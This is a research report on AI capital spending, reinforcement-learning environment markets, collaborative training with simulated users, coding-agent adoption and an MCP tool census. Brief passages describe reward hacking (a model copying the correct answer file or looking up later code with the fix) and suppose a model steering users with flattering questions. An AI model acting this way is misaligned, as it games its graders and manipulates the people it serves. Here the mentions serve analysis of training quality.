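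Microsoft says it keeps an agent's memory and software connections separate from the underlying model, so that "every model" can be replaced. This protects customers from depending on one model developer, but a customer who switches models still has an agent and is no closer to having an augmentation tool.

### Calculating the sunk part

The amount that a change of paradigm would destroy is

sunk part = cost × (1 − share of value kept after redeployment).

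Here is an illustration with invented numbers:

| | Cost | Share of value kept | Sunk part |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chips | $10 billion | 95% | $0.5 billion |
| Agent-only systems | $500 million | 30% | $350 million |

The chips cost 20 times as much as the agent-only systems, but the sunk part of their cost is only about 1.4 times as large. Each dollar spent on agent-only systems therefore commits its owner to agents about 14 times as much as a dollar spent on chips.

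The result is sensitive to the 95% figure, however, because each percentage point changes the chips' sunk part by $100 million. If the chips kept 96.5% of their value, the two sunk parts would be equal, and if they kept 80%, the chips' sunk part would be $2 billion.

Falling resale prices are weak evidence of lock-in, because chips lose value as they age, whatever runs on them. With a six-year life and even depreciation, $10 billion of chips would be worth about $6.7 billion after two years. An analyst should measure the further loss from switching the chips to other work at that point against the $6.7 billion. A 5% loss would be about $330 million.

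The share of value that chips keep also depends on how many owners switch at once. One company that moves its chips from agents to tools can expect the usual rent for them. If every company does this, there may not be enough work for all the chips, because agents can use a great deal of computation. Meta told investors that Muse, its agent app, is "very compute-intensive to run". If agents occupied half of all capacity and the tools that replaced them needed only a fifth as much, total demand would fall by 40%. Rents would drop, and the chips would keep far less than 95% of their value.

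Other customers might easily absorb some of that fall at present, since Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, describes demand for AWS capacity as "exceptionally strong". A larger fall would lose the owners money, but developers of augmentation tools might gain. Once a data centre is paid for, its owner gains from any customer who pays more than the running costs, so a glut of capacity would make those tools cheaper to run.

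The five tests give quite different results for the two kinds of spending.

| Test | Total capital spending | Spending on agent-only systems |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to agents? | No | Mostly |
| Cost of reversal? | Small for one owner, possibly large if all switch | A large share of a much smaller sum |
| Leads or lags? | Leads, since companies announce plans up to a year ahead | Probably leads, since firms set up permissions before handing over much work |
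| Separates open from closed? | Hardly at all | Somewhat |
| Does the source gain? | Yes, but investors can hold companies to their accounts | Yes, and vendors choose what to count |

Suppose spending plans above $700 billion had a probability of 0.9 if it were too late to change the dominant way of working with AI, and 0.8 if it were not, since AI used as a tool would also need data centres. The likelihood ratio would be about 1.1, which should barely change a funder's estimate. Spending on infrastructure that only agents use deserves more weight, but like adoption figures, it would also grow if agents were popular and change were still possible.

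### The argument from debt

All of this treats the problem as one of equipment. But the companies also have lenders and shareholders, whose expectations may be much harder to redeploy than a chip. The argument goes like this:

1. The companies have taken on obligations that they must meet whatever their chips are doing.
2. To meet them, they need far more revenue from AI than they have now.
3. Only products that replace labour can bring in that much, because wages are a far larger pool of money than software budgets.
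4. The companies and their financiers will therefore resist a move to augmentation tools, even if customers would prefer it.

If this is right, $10 billion of chips could keep 95% of their technical usefulness and still commit their owner to agents.

At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion of leases and other obligations. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, notes that the total of $1.08 trillion is about two years of revenue at the present rate, and that the commitments run past 2031. Love and Soper (2026), in *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth*, describe the industry's borrowing as unprecedented. *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), from the Italian regional news site LaC News24, puts bond sales by five large technology companies at $218 billion in the first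 nine months of the year.

Over the past twelve months, the four companies had $62 billion in cash left after investment, down from $209 billion a year earlier, by Fitzgerald's count. In the latest quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all spent more cash than their operations brought in.

But these companies don't depend on AI to pay their debts. Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes in the quarter and ended it with $265.1 billion in cash and marketable securities, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026). It also took in $82 billion from advertising that quarter. Some of the new money comes from selling shares, and the companies don't have to pay shareholders back even if the returns disappoint them. Alphabet recently raised $85 billion this way and Meta plans to raise $35 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft beats expectations fuelled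 by Azure cloud business* (2026).

The $730 billion at the middle of the 2026 plans would add about $96 billion a year in depreciation, assuming that 70% buys equipment lasting six years and the rest buys buildings lasting 20. Revenue would also have to cover electricity, staff and interest. AWS took in $46 billion in the latest quarter, up 39% on a year earlier, and Google Cloud took in $30.7 billion, up 103%. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, took in $33.2 billion, up 48%, according to *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending* (Martin, 2026). At an annual rate, the three together are taking in roughly $157 billion more than a year earlier.

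This comparison is crude because some cloud revenue has nothing to do with AI, Meta's spending mostly serves its own products, and each new year of purchases adds more depreciation. Still, it suggests that the sums aren't vastly more than customers already pay to rent computers. The figures don't show what customers use the computers for, so they can't establish that only replacing labour would make the spending profitable.

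### Where the argument is stronger

The argument is stronger for companies without a large older business to fall back on, especially OpenAI. Microsoft's July figures give a rough idea of how much OpenAI has promised to spend. Microsoft had $678 billion of signed contracts for future work, up 84% in a year, or 25% excluding OpenAI. The total a year earlier was therefore about $368 billion. Even if none of that was OpenAI's, 25% growth would bring other customers' contracts to only about $460 billion. That leaves at least $210 billion for OpenAI, nearly a third of the total, and this covers only its commitments to Microsoft.

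OpenAI will need a lot of revenue to pay such bills, and a shift that halved customers' use of AI would be a serious problem for it. Microsoft would be affected too, but less than the backlog suggests, since nearly 90% of its cloud revenue in the last financial year came from customers that don't develop frontier models.

The companies' statements to investors only partly support the claim about labour. Jassy says that AWS could reach a trillion dollars in annual revenue within five to ten years. He bases this forecast largely on *inference*, the running of trained models, which already brings in well over half of AWS's AI revenue. Both tools and agents need inference. Google and Meta may earn money from agents in ways that have little to do with wages. Gene Munster, an investor whom Love and Soper quote, sees Google's larger challenge as building agents that shop for their users and taking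 a cut of each purchase.

Microsoft comes closest to making this argument. Nadella told investors that companies usually pay for Copilot subscriptions out of their IT budgets. As agents take on more valuable work, he expects other departments to pay as well, with charges that rise with use. This would appeal to a seller because the number of employees limits revenue from subscriptions, while revenue from agents can grow with the amount of work. For example, at an invented price of $40 a month each, subscriptions for a firm of 50 lawyers would bring in $24,000 a year. If the firm instead paid $25 for each brief an agent wrote, 4,000 briefs a year would bring in $100,000.

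A weaker version of the argument still holds. Sellers may prefer agents because they use more computation, whether or not they replace workers. Companies that need to keep their chips in use therefore have a reason to promote agents through pricing and default settings. But this is a commercial bias that a large enough customer or a better product could overcome.

Subscriptions also give Microsoft some reason to want customers to keep their employees rather than replace them with agents. Microsoft had more than 30 million paid Copilot seats in July, and a customer that replaces an employee with an agent may cancel that employee's seat.

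Share prices are a poor guide to whether it is too late to change the dominant way of working with AI. Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion of market value the day after its October results, although it had left its spending plan unchanged. Martin thinks Microsoft's investors worry more about how it finances its spending than about demand. If the companies could no longer get financing, they would presumably cut future orders first, and that could happen however people were using AI.

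A funder who takes the debt argument seriously should look for two things that total capital spending doesn't show: loan or supply contracts whose terms depend on sales of agents, and the balance between subscriptions and usage charges. Microsoft says the number of Copilot customers paying by use grew by more than 75% in a quarter, but without a starting figure, that growth rate doesn't show how much money is involved. If usage charges overtook subscriptions while customers were cutting seats, Microsoft would have much less to lose from replacing the people who use its software.

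## The market for reinforcement-learning environments

The same chips can run an augmentation tool or an autonomous agent, but a model may suit one better than the other, depending on how its developer trained it. A growing part of that training takes place in *reinforcement-learning (RL) environments*, which are simulated workplaces with tasks and an automatic grader. A specialised industry now sells these environments to AI developers. If nearly all of them train models to finish jobs alone, and replacing them would be expensive, that would be a sign that it is becoming too late to change the dominant way of working with AI.

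### How a spreadsheet clone trains a model

A developer that wants its model to get better at spreadsheets might buy or build an environment, in this case a working copy of a program like Excel in which the model can click on cells, type formulas and open menus. A task adds an instruction ("make a pivot table showing revenue by region"), raw sales data and a grader. For this task, the grader can be a short program that compares the model's table with a correct one.

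The model attempts the task many times, and its attempts differ because a language model chooses each step partly at random. Say it makes eight attempts and gets the table right in two. The grader gives those two a score of 1 and the other six a score of 0. GRPO, a common training method, then works out how much better or worse each attempt was than the rest:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores.

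The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The training software adjusts the model to make the steps in successful attempts more likely and those in failures less likely. After many rounds on many such tasks, the model makes pivot tables reliably.

If all eight attempts had failed, or all eight had succeeded, every score would have equalled the average and the model would have learned nothing. A useful task therefore has to be hard but possible. Barber and Denain, writing for the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute, interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups, leading AI developers and newer labs. Several wanted a model to succeed in at least 2–3% of its attempts at a new task, or at least once in 64 or 128 tries. One suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

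The interviewees' main worry about quality was *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score without doing the job. In the spreadsheet example, a model might find the file containing the correct table and copy it. In coding tasks, models have looked up later versions of the software that already contained the fix. Making a grader that resists this can take many rounds of revision.

### Why checkable work comes first

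A training run with 5,000 tasks and 64 attempts at each produces 320,000 attempts that need scores. Few developers could pay people to score them all. Developers therefore began with mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, and have moved on to office work that is also easy to check. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs "index very heavily on what's valuable and what is quantifiable".

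This may push models towards autonomy. In the pivot-table task, the instruction is complete, there is nobody to ask, and only the finished table counts. The model gets no reward for checking whether the sales manager wanted returned goods left out, or for showing her two ways of grouping the regions. Work that depends on such choices, like deciding which arguments a legal brief should make, is also harder to grade and so less likely to be made into a task.

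*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence. The researchers took existing coding and web-research tasks, made the instructions vague, and added a simulated user, a second language model that had the full instructions and could answer questions. Each simulated user also had a preference about the interaction, such as getting all the questions at the start or none at all. The researchers trained one version of an agent only on whether it completed the task, and another that also gained or lost points for how much effort its questions demanded and whether it respected the user's preference.

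| Change from the original model, in points | Trained on task success only | Trained on interaction too |
|---|---|---|
| Coding: task success | +18 | +18 |
| Coding: quality of questions | −1 | +32 |
| Coding: respect for preferences | −12 | +20 |
| Web research: task success | +7 | +8 |
| Web research: quality of questions | +2 | +10 |
| Web research: respect for preferences | −17 | +12 |

Training on task success alone made the agent better at the work but worse at accommodating the user. Rewarding both task success and accommodation hardly reduced task success. These results come from one mid-sized model and simulated users, so they show that training on task success alone can make an agent less accommodating, but not how large the effect is in commercial products.

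Environments also teach skills that augmentation tools would need. Someone who directs her own spreadsheet work still wants software that builds a pivot table correctly when she asks for one, so developers would buy some of the same tasks if they were building such tools. They would have less reason to expect training on those tasks to produce good collaboration as well. Chetan Rane, who runs agent and environment products at the data company Scale AI, says there is proof that RL training generalises somewhat to unfamiliar situations, but with "fundamental limitations".

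### Training with a user in the loop

Research on training models to work with people is at least as old as the environment boom. The best-known example is *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), from Stanford and Microsoft. Ordinary training on human ratings usually scores a model's next reply, which favours a complete-looking answer over a question. For each possible reply, *CollabLLM* instead simulates the next few turns of conversation, with another model playing the user, and scores the whole exchange on its final result, its length and how engaging it is.

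When a user made a vague request for code to split a text file into words, the original model guessed what the user wanted and deleted common words. CollabLLM asked about the details first and produced code that passed every test. On a separate set of ambiguous questions, it asked for clarification 53% of the time, compared with 15% for GPT-4o. But it also asked more needless questions. It answered clear requests directly only 72% of the time, compared with 96% for GPT-4o.

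Wu and colleagues then had 201 paid online workers write documents with different assistants. Those who used CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time than those who used the original model.

A later experiment suggests that the simulated user matters a great deal. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained several copies of one small model, varying only the simulator. They trained one copy with a general-purpose model told to act as a user, and another with a simulator trained on messages real people had sent to OpenAI's models. Then 283 participants wrote blog posts, stories or personal statements, comparing two assistants' replies side by side at each turn.

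The copy trained with the role-playing model won 51% of comparisons with the original assistant, which is no better than chance. The copy trained with the human-based simulator won 58%. On a separate benchmark, the simulator-trained copy had its largest advantage over the role-play-trained copy in creative writing, and the two did not differ significantly in mathematics or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success in mathematics and coding depends mostly on solving the problem, while open-ended work depends on adapting to what the user wants as the conversation develops.

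These results seem to conflict with those of CollabLLM, which also used a role-playing model but found gains with real people. Differences in the starting models and rewards may explain this.

An agent can look more capable than it is when a language model plays the user. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues at Meta, 2026) tested one agent on a set of customer-service jobs. It succeeded 63.6% of the time with real users, but 82–84% of the time when leading models played the user, because those models are too cooperative. The researchers then trained a user simulator on human conversations, including some in which people had explained why they sent each message. They also trained it to reproduce 13 awkward behaviours, such as changing the requirements partway through or refusing to clarify a request.

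An agent they trained with this simulator outperformed one trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, including when tested with each of nine other simulators. A large developer is therefore already working on the method, although a research paper doesn't show that the developer trains its products this way.

*Not Every User Says It All* (2026) studies users who leave out information that the agent needs. None of the training schedules it compares served those users better than training with users who supplied everything. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) presents simulated users that rate the assistant after every turn, which could provide more detailed rewards.

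Even when these methods work, they mostly produce an agent that consults its user well. Sun and colleagues give up to one point for completing the task and subtract half a point for a question that requires the user to check something. CollabLLM's reward subtracts points for text the user has to read or write. These penalties are sensible for someone who wants a job done. But an augmentation tool for lawyers might need to ask its user to read a precedent and form a view of it, and rewards like these would train a model not to ask for that.

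An environment for that kind of tool would need to grade both the finished brief and how well the person understood and decided the matter. Suh and colleagues mention a closer example, a model that other researchers trained to teach a simulated student instead of solving the problem for the student.

### What environments cost

Most deals are private, so the best public prices come from interviews. Barber and Denain collected figures from buyers and sellers, and took the price of a basic copy of a website from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The last row is an estimate by Mechanize, the company that considers full automation inevitable.

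| Item | Typical cost |
|---|---|
| One task | $200–2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a simple website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Exclusive rights | 4–5 times the non-exclusive price |
| Supply contract | Often six or seven figures a quarter |
| Computing to train on one task | About $2,400 |

Mechanize sells environments, and its estimate that training on a task costs $2,400 helps justify high prices. If the estimate is right, a buyer who saves $800 by choosing a poor task may waste $2,400 on computing. The argument is reasonable, but the estimate needs confirmation from someone who doesn't sell tasks.

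One copy of an application can support hundreds of tasks. If a $300,000 copy supports 250 tasks, it adds $1,200 to the cost of each, about as much as a typical task costs to write. Coding tasks often don't need a copy, because a developer can start from an existing software project and its tests.

The interviewees expected enterprise workflows, such as filing an expense report or updating customer records, to be a major area of growth. They also saw growing demand for longer tasks that span several programs. Some described interest in environments where the agent deals with a user over several turns, but this was one of several smaller directions. In an example from Kourabi and Patel's *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026), an agent halfway through a programming task could get a message in a simulated Slack asking it to change a feature.

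### How big the market is

The most quoted figure for the market, $1 billion, comes from a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than that on environments over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* (2026) gives a much lower estimate. In January, the venture-capital firm put Anthropic's spending at tens of millions of dollars a year and expected the total to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. If "tens of millions" means $20 million to $90 million, that growth would bring the total to between $60 million and $450 million.

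One figure is an amount that a company discussed, while the other is an outsider's estimate of actual purchases from vendors of coding and computer-use environments. The estimate may leave out other kinds of environment and the cost of Anthropic's own teams.

Wing also has a stake in the market. It led a funding round for Bespoke Labs, an environment builder that has raised $40 million in total (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Wing would gain from making the market look large, so its low estimate of current spending is fairly credible, but its growth forecast deserves more caution.

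The year Anthropic was planning for ended in September 2026, and no confirmed total seems to have come out. Later figures mostly describe a wider market for training data, which includes experts' written answers and ratings as well as environments. Mercor, which hires professionals as contractors to produce such data, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of large general-purpose models. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, attributes these numbers to a financial document described by The Information. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to these contractors.

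Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies set up to sell environments, nearly all with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Some consolidation has followed, with Mercor buying one of them, Deeptune, in July (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). In November, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion (PYMNTS, 2026, *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform*). Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, argues that every job in the economy will need its own reliable agent, though he also expects more people to work alongside agents.

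Scale AI's work has also shifted toward RL. Rane said in February that more than half of the company's training work involved RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). These figures cover only one company, and Kourabi and Patel say several labs mostly stopped hiring it after Meta's investment, so the mix could have changed partly because the remaining customers wanted different things. Researchers also used RL to train CollabLLM. A move to RL shows that developers are training models by scoring their attempts, but the direction of that training depends on what they reward.

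In November 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, reported that American companies sell roughly $500 million of data to Chinese AI labs and identified at least nine vendors. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) traces the figure to Forbes, which gave it as annual spending by the six largest Chinese labs on American data-labelling firms. Only part of this is for environments, and EconoTimes adds that the reports contain no separate estimate for them.

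For a funder, how easily these products can be resold may matter more than the size of the sales. ChinaTalk reports that selling a finished product to another customer costs almost nothing, and Chinese labs have reportedly bought the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI. American developers sometimes pay four to five times as much for exclusive rights to prevent this. A good collaborative training set could spread just as cheaply, and its sponsor would presumably be happy for rivals to have it.

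### What would survive a change of direction

Some parts of this market could make it hard for developers to move away from agents. Kourabi and Patel report that a developer buys a website copy once and reuses it for later models, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. Developers also keep records of models' past attempts at tasks and use them to train new models. A developer that switched to collaborative training would have years of graders and recorded attempts for solo work, but very few for work with a user.

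Small suppliers with one to three customers build what those customers ask for. This could add to lock-in, but it also means that most would have to try to supply collaborative tasks if their main customer ordered them. Mercor's lawyers and doctors could write a rubric for how well an assistant supports a colleague's decision as easily as one for a finished document, though they might disagree more about the scores.

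Many environments also lose their value quickly. Once a model passes a task most of the time, it has little left to learn from that task. ChinaTalk argues that this gives vendors a reason to sell to as many customers as possible before a product loses its value, and that a developer who waits may be able to have a leading model build the environment instead. Wing describes graders that drift and environments that need constant refreshing.

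Some graders were flawed from the start. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), from the Chinese business news site 虎嗅, notes that OpenAI stopped using the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified after finding serious problems in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it audited. If developers have to keep replacing their tasks, they could switch to different kinds of tasks when they do. The law firm in the earlier example had a similar opportunity when its vendor withdrew an old version.

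Sun and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence that the assets can be reused. They took existing coding tasks, hid part of the instructions, added a simulated user and kept the original measure of success. The pivot-table task could change in the same way. The instruction would become "summarise these sales for the board", and only the simulated manager would know that she wants them by region and without returned goods. The spreadsheet copy and most of the grader would still work.

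Believable users are harder to get. Suh and colleagues got their gains from records of how people behave, and such records are expensive. According to the 虎嗅 article, developers in China pay 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for one record of a person using an application, and about 10,000 yuan for a complete recording of a piece of work. Buying 10,000 of the application records would cost 10 to 30 million yuan, or roughly $1.5–4.4 million.

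The data needed to simulate an engaged user could also gradually become scarce, because as people delegate more, fewer new records will show them directing the work. Suh and colleagues trained their simulator on conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, before most people had an agent to delegate to. A funder could keep such simulations possible fairly cheaply by paying to record professionals at work with today's tools.

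On balance, the market looks easier to redirect than its growth suggests. A better indicator than growth would be the share of new tasks that reward a model for leaving decisions to its user. Counting every task with a simulated user would be misleading, because an agent that talks to customers about airline refunds may still replace the clerk who handled them.

| Test | Total spending on environments | Share of new tasks that leave decisions to the user |
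|---|---|---|
| Specific to agents? | Partly, since tools need many of the same skills | Yes |
| Cost of reversal? | Moderate, since developers can adapt many tasks and replace others anyway | Can be estimated from the price of collaborative tasks |
| Leads or lags? | Leads, since training comes before release | Leads |
| Separates open from closed? | Poorly | Somewhat, though a low share may only reflect low demand |
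| Does the source gain? | Often, since vendors and investors supply most figures | Little, if a neutral researcher asks both buyers and sellers |

Nobody publishes this share, but a funder could estimate it with a study like Barber and Denain's, which reached 18 sources through nine calls and nine written exchanges. A researcher could repeat that every six months for very little money. If the share stayed near zero while collaborative tasks were cheap and effective, that would suggest the obstacle is low demand from developers, which a larger supply of tasks wouldn't change.

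### A collaborative training set for $23 million

The published prices allow a rough estimate of the cost of building an alternative. Suppose a funder wanted 5,000 collaborative tasks across 20 detailed copies of professional software, such as a legal research database or a hospital records system.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 5,000 × $1,000 | $5 million |
| Application copies | 20 × $300,000 | $6 million |
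| Training compute | 5,000 × $2,400 | $12 million |
| Total | | $23 million |

The total would be $13.4 million with the cheapest tasks and the simplest copies, and $28 million with $2,000 tasks and detailed copies. Computing is the largest cost in every case, and its figure comes from Mechanize's estimate for ordinary tasks. Conversations with a simulated user take longer, and the simulator needs computing power too. If these two factors doubled the computing cost, the total would rise from $23 million to $35 million.

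A large foundation could afford this sum. It is about 2% of what Anthropic reportedly discussed spending in a year, and much less than 1% of the $19 billion that Barber and Denain cite as OpenAI's projected spending on research computing for 2026.

The estimate leaves out several costs, including upkeep. If models outgrew the tasks every year but the application copies lasted, each further year would cost $17 million, bringing the total for three years to $57 million. A foundation with $50 million could start such a programme but could not pay for all three years.

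Another cost is testing with real people. Suh and colleagues call this the measure that matters and acknowledge that it is expensive. Wu and colleagues paid their participants $10 for a conversation of about half an hour. A lawyer might charge $100 for the same time, so having one lawyer try each of the 5,000 tasks once would add $500,000. Using lawyers instead of simulators throughout training, at 64 attempts per task, would take 320,000 conversations and cost $32 million, more than the whole programme.

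The estimate also assumes that somebody can write the graders. A thousand dollars buys a task with a clear measure of success, but it may not buy a reliable way to score whether a lawyer understood her own argument better after using the tool. A poor measure would encourage reward hacking. For example, training could reward a model for flattering questions that make users feel in charge while steering them to the answer it would have given anyway. A funder might have to pay for a year of research on measurement before ordering any tasks.

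The largest omission is a developer willing to train on the set. The $12 million pays for computing but not for access to a leading model, and a developer would have to divert time and staff from other tasks. According to 虎嗅, model companies now calculate the return on their data purchases, test how a model performs without a given dataset, and blacklist suppliers of bad data. A collaborative set would have to pass such tests on measures the developer already cares about.

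Sun and colleagues' results would help to make that case, since their agent learned to work with users with almost no loss in task success. A funder could make the $11 million for tasks and application copies conditional on a developer committing in advance to a trial. If no developer agreed, the funder could still train an openly available model to show that the set works, but this would not change the products that most people already use.

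## Developer tools: coding assistants and the census of agent tools

Programmers have already changed their usual way of working with AI once. In early 2025, far more users of the code editor Cursor used it to complete lines of code than to carry out whole tasks, but within a year the proportions had reversed. A funder could conclude either that agents are now entrenched in software development or that programmers' habits are still easy to change.

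### Two features of one editor

Cursor's completion feature, Tab, predicts what a programmer is about to type. If she is adding a billing address to a sign-up form and has written the first new field, Tab might suggest the next few. She presses the Tab key to accept them or keeps typing to ignore them. If she instead tells Cursor's agent to "add a billing address to the sign-up form", it finds the relevant files, edits them and runs the tests.

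Cursor's co-founder, Truell (2026), writes in *The third era of AI software development* that Cursor had about 2.5 Tab users for every agent user in March 2025, but two agent users for every Tab user by 26 February 2026. He adds that most users never touch the Tab key.

These ratios don't show how many people gave up completion. Suppose Cursor had 100,000 agent users and 250,000 Tab users in March 2025. If the number of agent users then grew fivefold, to 500,000, the later ratio would mean that Tab still had 250,000 users. Truell says that agent usage grew more than 15-fold. He may mean requests rather than people, but if the number of agent users grew 15-fold, Tab would have had 750,000 users, three times as many as at the start.

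The word "agent" also covers two different ways of working. A synchronous agent works while the programmer watches and responds, which Truell says keeps her "in the loop at every step". A cloud agent runs on its own virtual machine, sometimes for hours, and returns logs, video recordings and a live preview. On Feng and colleagues' scale, a programmer who responds to a synchronous agent at every step is a collaborator or a consultant, while one who only reviews a cloud agent's finished work is closer to an approver. Some people who stopped using Tab may therefore still be directing their work.

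### Reading the reversal both ways

Later figures support the view that agents have become the dominant way for developers to work with AI. Cursor reports that AI edits per developer nearly tripled during 2026 and that the median pull request more than doubled in size. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's shared code, which colleagues normally review before accepting. At Cursor, cloud agents created 35% of accepted pull requests in February, and Truell expected such agents to do the vast majority of development work within a year.

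Programmers also seem to be checking less. In Cursor's spring report, the share of developers who let agents commit code (save it to the project's history) without a manual step rose from 10% to around 40% in a month. Gergely, writing in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, takes this to mean that these developers no longer check the code personally. But they may still check it at the pull-request stage.

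The most engaged 10% of Cursor's users account for nearly two-thirds of the text its models process. In the most engaged of the four groups that Cursor compares, 86.6% of users had started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of users between the 50th and 90th percentiles of engagement. Cursor asks whether the heavy users are an early sign of how everyone will work, but they might equally be people whose projects happen to suit agents.

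Cursor found that in June 2026, about a third of cloud-agent conversations with a single user message led to a pull request, and teams accepted 67% of those pull requests. Over four-fifths of conversations with 12 or more user messages led to one, and teams accepted 59%. So about 22% of the short conversations produced accepted code, compared with at least 47% of the long ones. People may simply persist longer with work they care about, but even the most autonomous product seems to be more useful when its user stays involved.

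The speed of the reversal is the best evidence for the opposite view. By Truell's account, Tab had been the main way of using Cursor for nearly two years. Anyone who inferred lock-in from Tab's lead in March 2025 would have been wrong within 12 months, much like someone who inferred it from Betamax's position in 1977. Switching to agents took Cursor users little effort, because both features were in the same editor and worked on the same files. If a much better completion tool appeared, they could try it just as easily.

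But it may be harder to stop delegating to coding agents than it was to start. A programmer who starts delegating already understands her code. If she stops a year later, she has to take over code that an agent wrote in the meantime, which she may not understand.

### Changing products but keeping agents

A company's own usage data excludes everyone who has switched to a competitor. For *AI Coding Agents* (2026), which covers the wider market, JetBrains surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July and found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. JetBrains sells programming software, including its own agents, though only about 9% of developers use its AI products and the survey shows rivals far ahead.

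| Used at work by | January 2026 | May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 18% | 39% |
| Codex | 3% | 16% |
| Cursor | 18% | 12% |

The share of GitHub Copilot, which popularised AI-assisted coding, fell from 29% to 21% in a year. Developers can evidently switch suppliers easily, since Cursor lost a third of its share in about half a year. But the products that gained the most, Claude Code and Codex, are both agents, so these shifts are little evidence of how hard it would be to give up agents.

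Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports much lower numbers than JetBrains. In April, 37% of respondents used agents at work daily, up from 14% in the company's 2025 survey, and total use was 59%. The gap with JetBrains is partly because Stack Overflow's respondents included students, academics and executives, and its question covered work outside software. Among developers alone, daily use was 40%. The surveys also took place at different times, and each respondent had to decide what counted as an agent.

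Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* notes that Stack Overflow changed both its question and how it identified professional developers in its 2026 annual survey. Part of any jump between 2025 and 2026 could therefore come from the new wording.

Public records of code show autonomous work much better than directed work. Cursor's background agent signs its commits, while changes made in the editor appear under the programmer's name. Amplifying, a tracker of public code, therefore treats its count of 1.1 million Cursor commits as a minimum. The analytics company Jellyfish reports that agents open nearly half of the pull requests at top AI adopters, but it counts any pull request with a commit by an agent, however much a person contributed to the rest.

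A funder who wants to know whether people still direct the work would need to ask about that specifically. Stack Overflow's headline finding, that people still mostly monitor the agents they use at work, is more informative than the number of people who use agents.

### A census of 177,436 agent tools

How quickly developers could go back also depends on what they have built around agents. The large stock of connectors that let AI systems use other software may be one factor. Most follow the *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, a widely used open standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data. To give AI systems access to a calendar, for example, someone writes an MCP server, a small program that offers functions such as "list events" and "create event". Each function is called a tool in MCP, so an MCP tool is much smaller than an augmentation tool and may be part of one.

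*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) presents a census of these tools, conducted for the UK government's AI Security Institute and covering the period from the standard's release in November 2024 to February 2026. Stein searched the code-sharing site GitHub for projects that described themselves as MCP servers and that at least one user had starred, then added servers from Smithery, a specialised registry. This produced 73,338 candidates. Stein then removed duplicates, unstarred projects and those that a language model judged not to be working servers with clearly described tools. This left 19,388 servers offering 177,436 tools.

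The model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also sorted the tools into three groups, using a scheme adapted from a US government standards body. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the AI system, for example by editing a file or sending an email. People with graduate degrees in machine learning sorted a sample without seeing the model's answers and agreed with it 81% of the time.

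Only 36% of the tools were action tools. But most tools have few users, so Stein also weighted them by downloads from two large software libraries, NPM and PyPI. These had figures for 3,854 of the servers. Since a download doesn't show which tools on a server an agent then calls, Stein counted one use of every tool for each download:

action share = Σ(downloads × action tools) / Σ(downloads × all tools).

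Suppose people download a calendar server 1,000 times and a browser server 500 times. The calendar server has five tools, two of them for action, and the browser server has 20, 18 of them for action. The action share is (2,000 + 9,000) / (5,000 + 10,000), or 73%. The browser server accounts for a third of the downloads but two-thirds of the weight, only because its author divided it into more tools.

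By this measure, action tools rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, and from 21% to 71% for servers published by registered companies. Stein attributes the increase mainly to tools that control a browser or a whole computer.

The AI Security Institute's blog post about the same study, *How are AI Agents used?*, gives the starting value as 24% in a chart caption. The most likely explanation is that the post used an earlier run of the data, since several of its other figures also differ slightly and some of its series end in January 2026, while the paper's end in February. The paper documents its method, so its figure of 27% is the better one to cite.

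The three-point gap matters less than how unreliable any starting value is. The standard was brand new in November 2024, so there were few downloads to measure. Stein also collected descriptions of the older servers only once, in October 2025. If a server could only read data at first and gained action tools later, the method counts its early downloads as partly action. The true starting share may therefore have been lower than either figure.

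The 65% figure also has limits. The 13 most popular NPM servers account for 79% of NPM downloads, so a few products can move the total. Stein warns that downloads may mostly reflect what developers are trying out rather than what they use routinely. A cloud agent that sets up a fresh machine for each task might also download the same server many times, while someone using a ready-made connector in a chatbot would add nothing to the count.

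The early growth in the action share may partly reflect the order in which developers built connectors for the standard. They may have started with connectors that read data, which are safer and easier to build, and later added ones that act. If so, the share would have risen even if people's reliance on agents had not changed.

### What agents are offered and what they do

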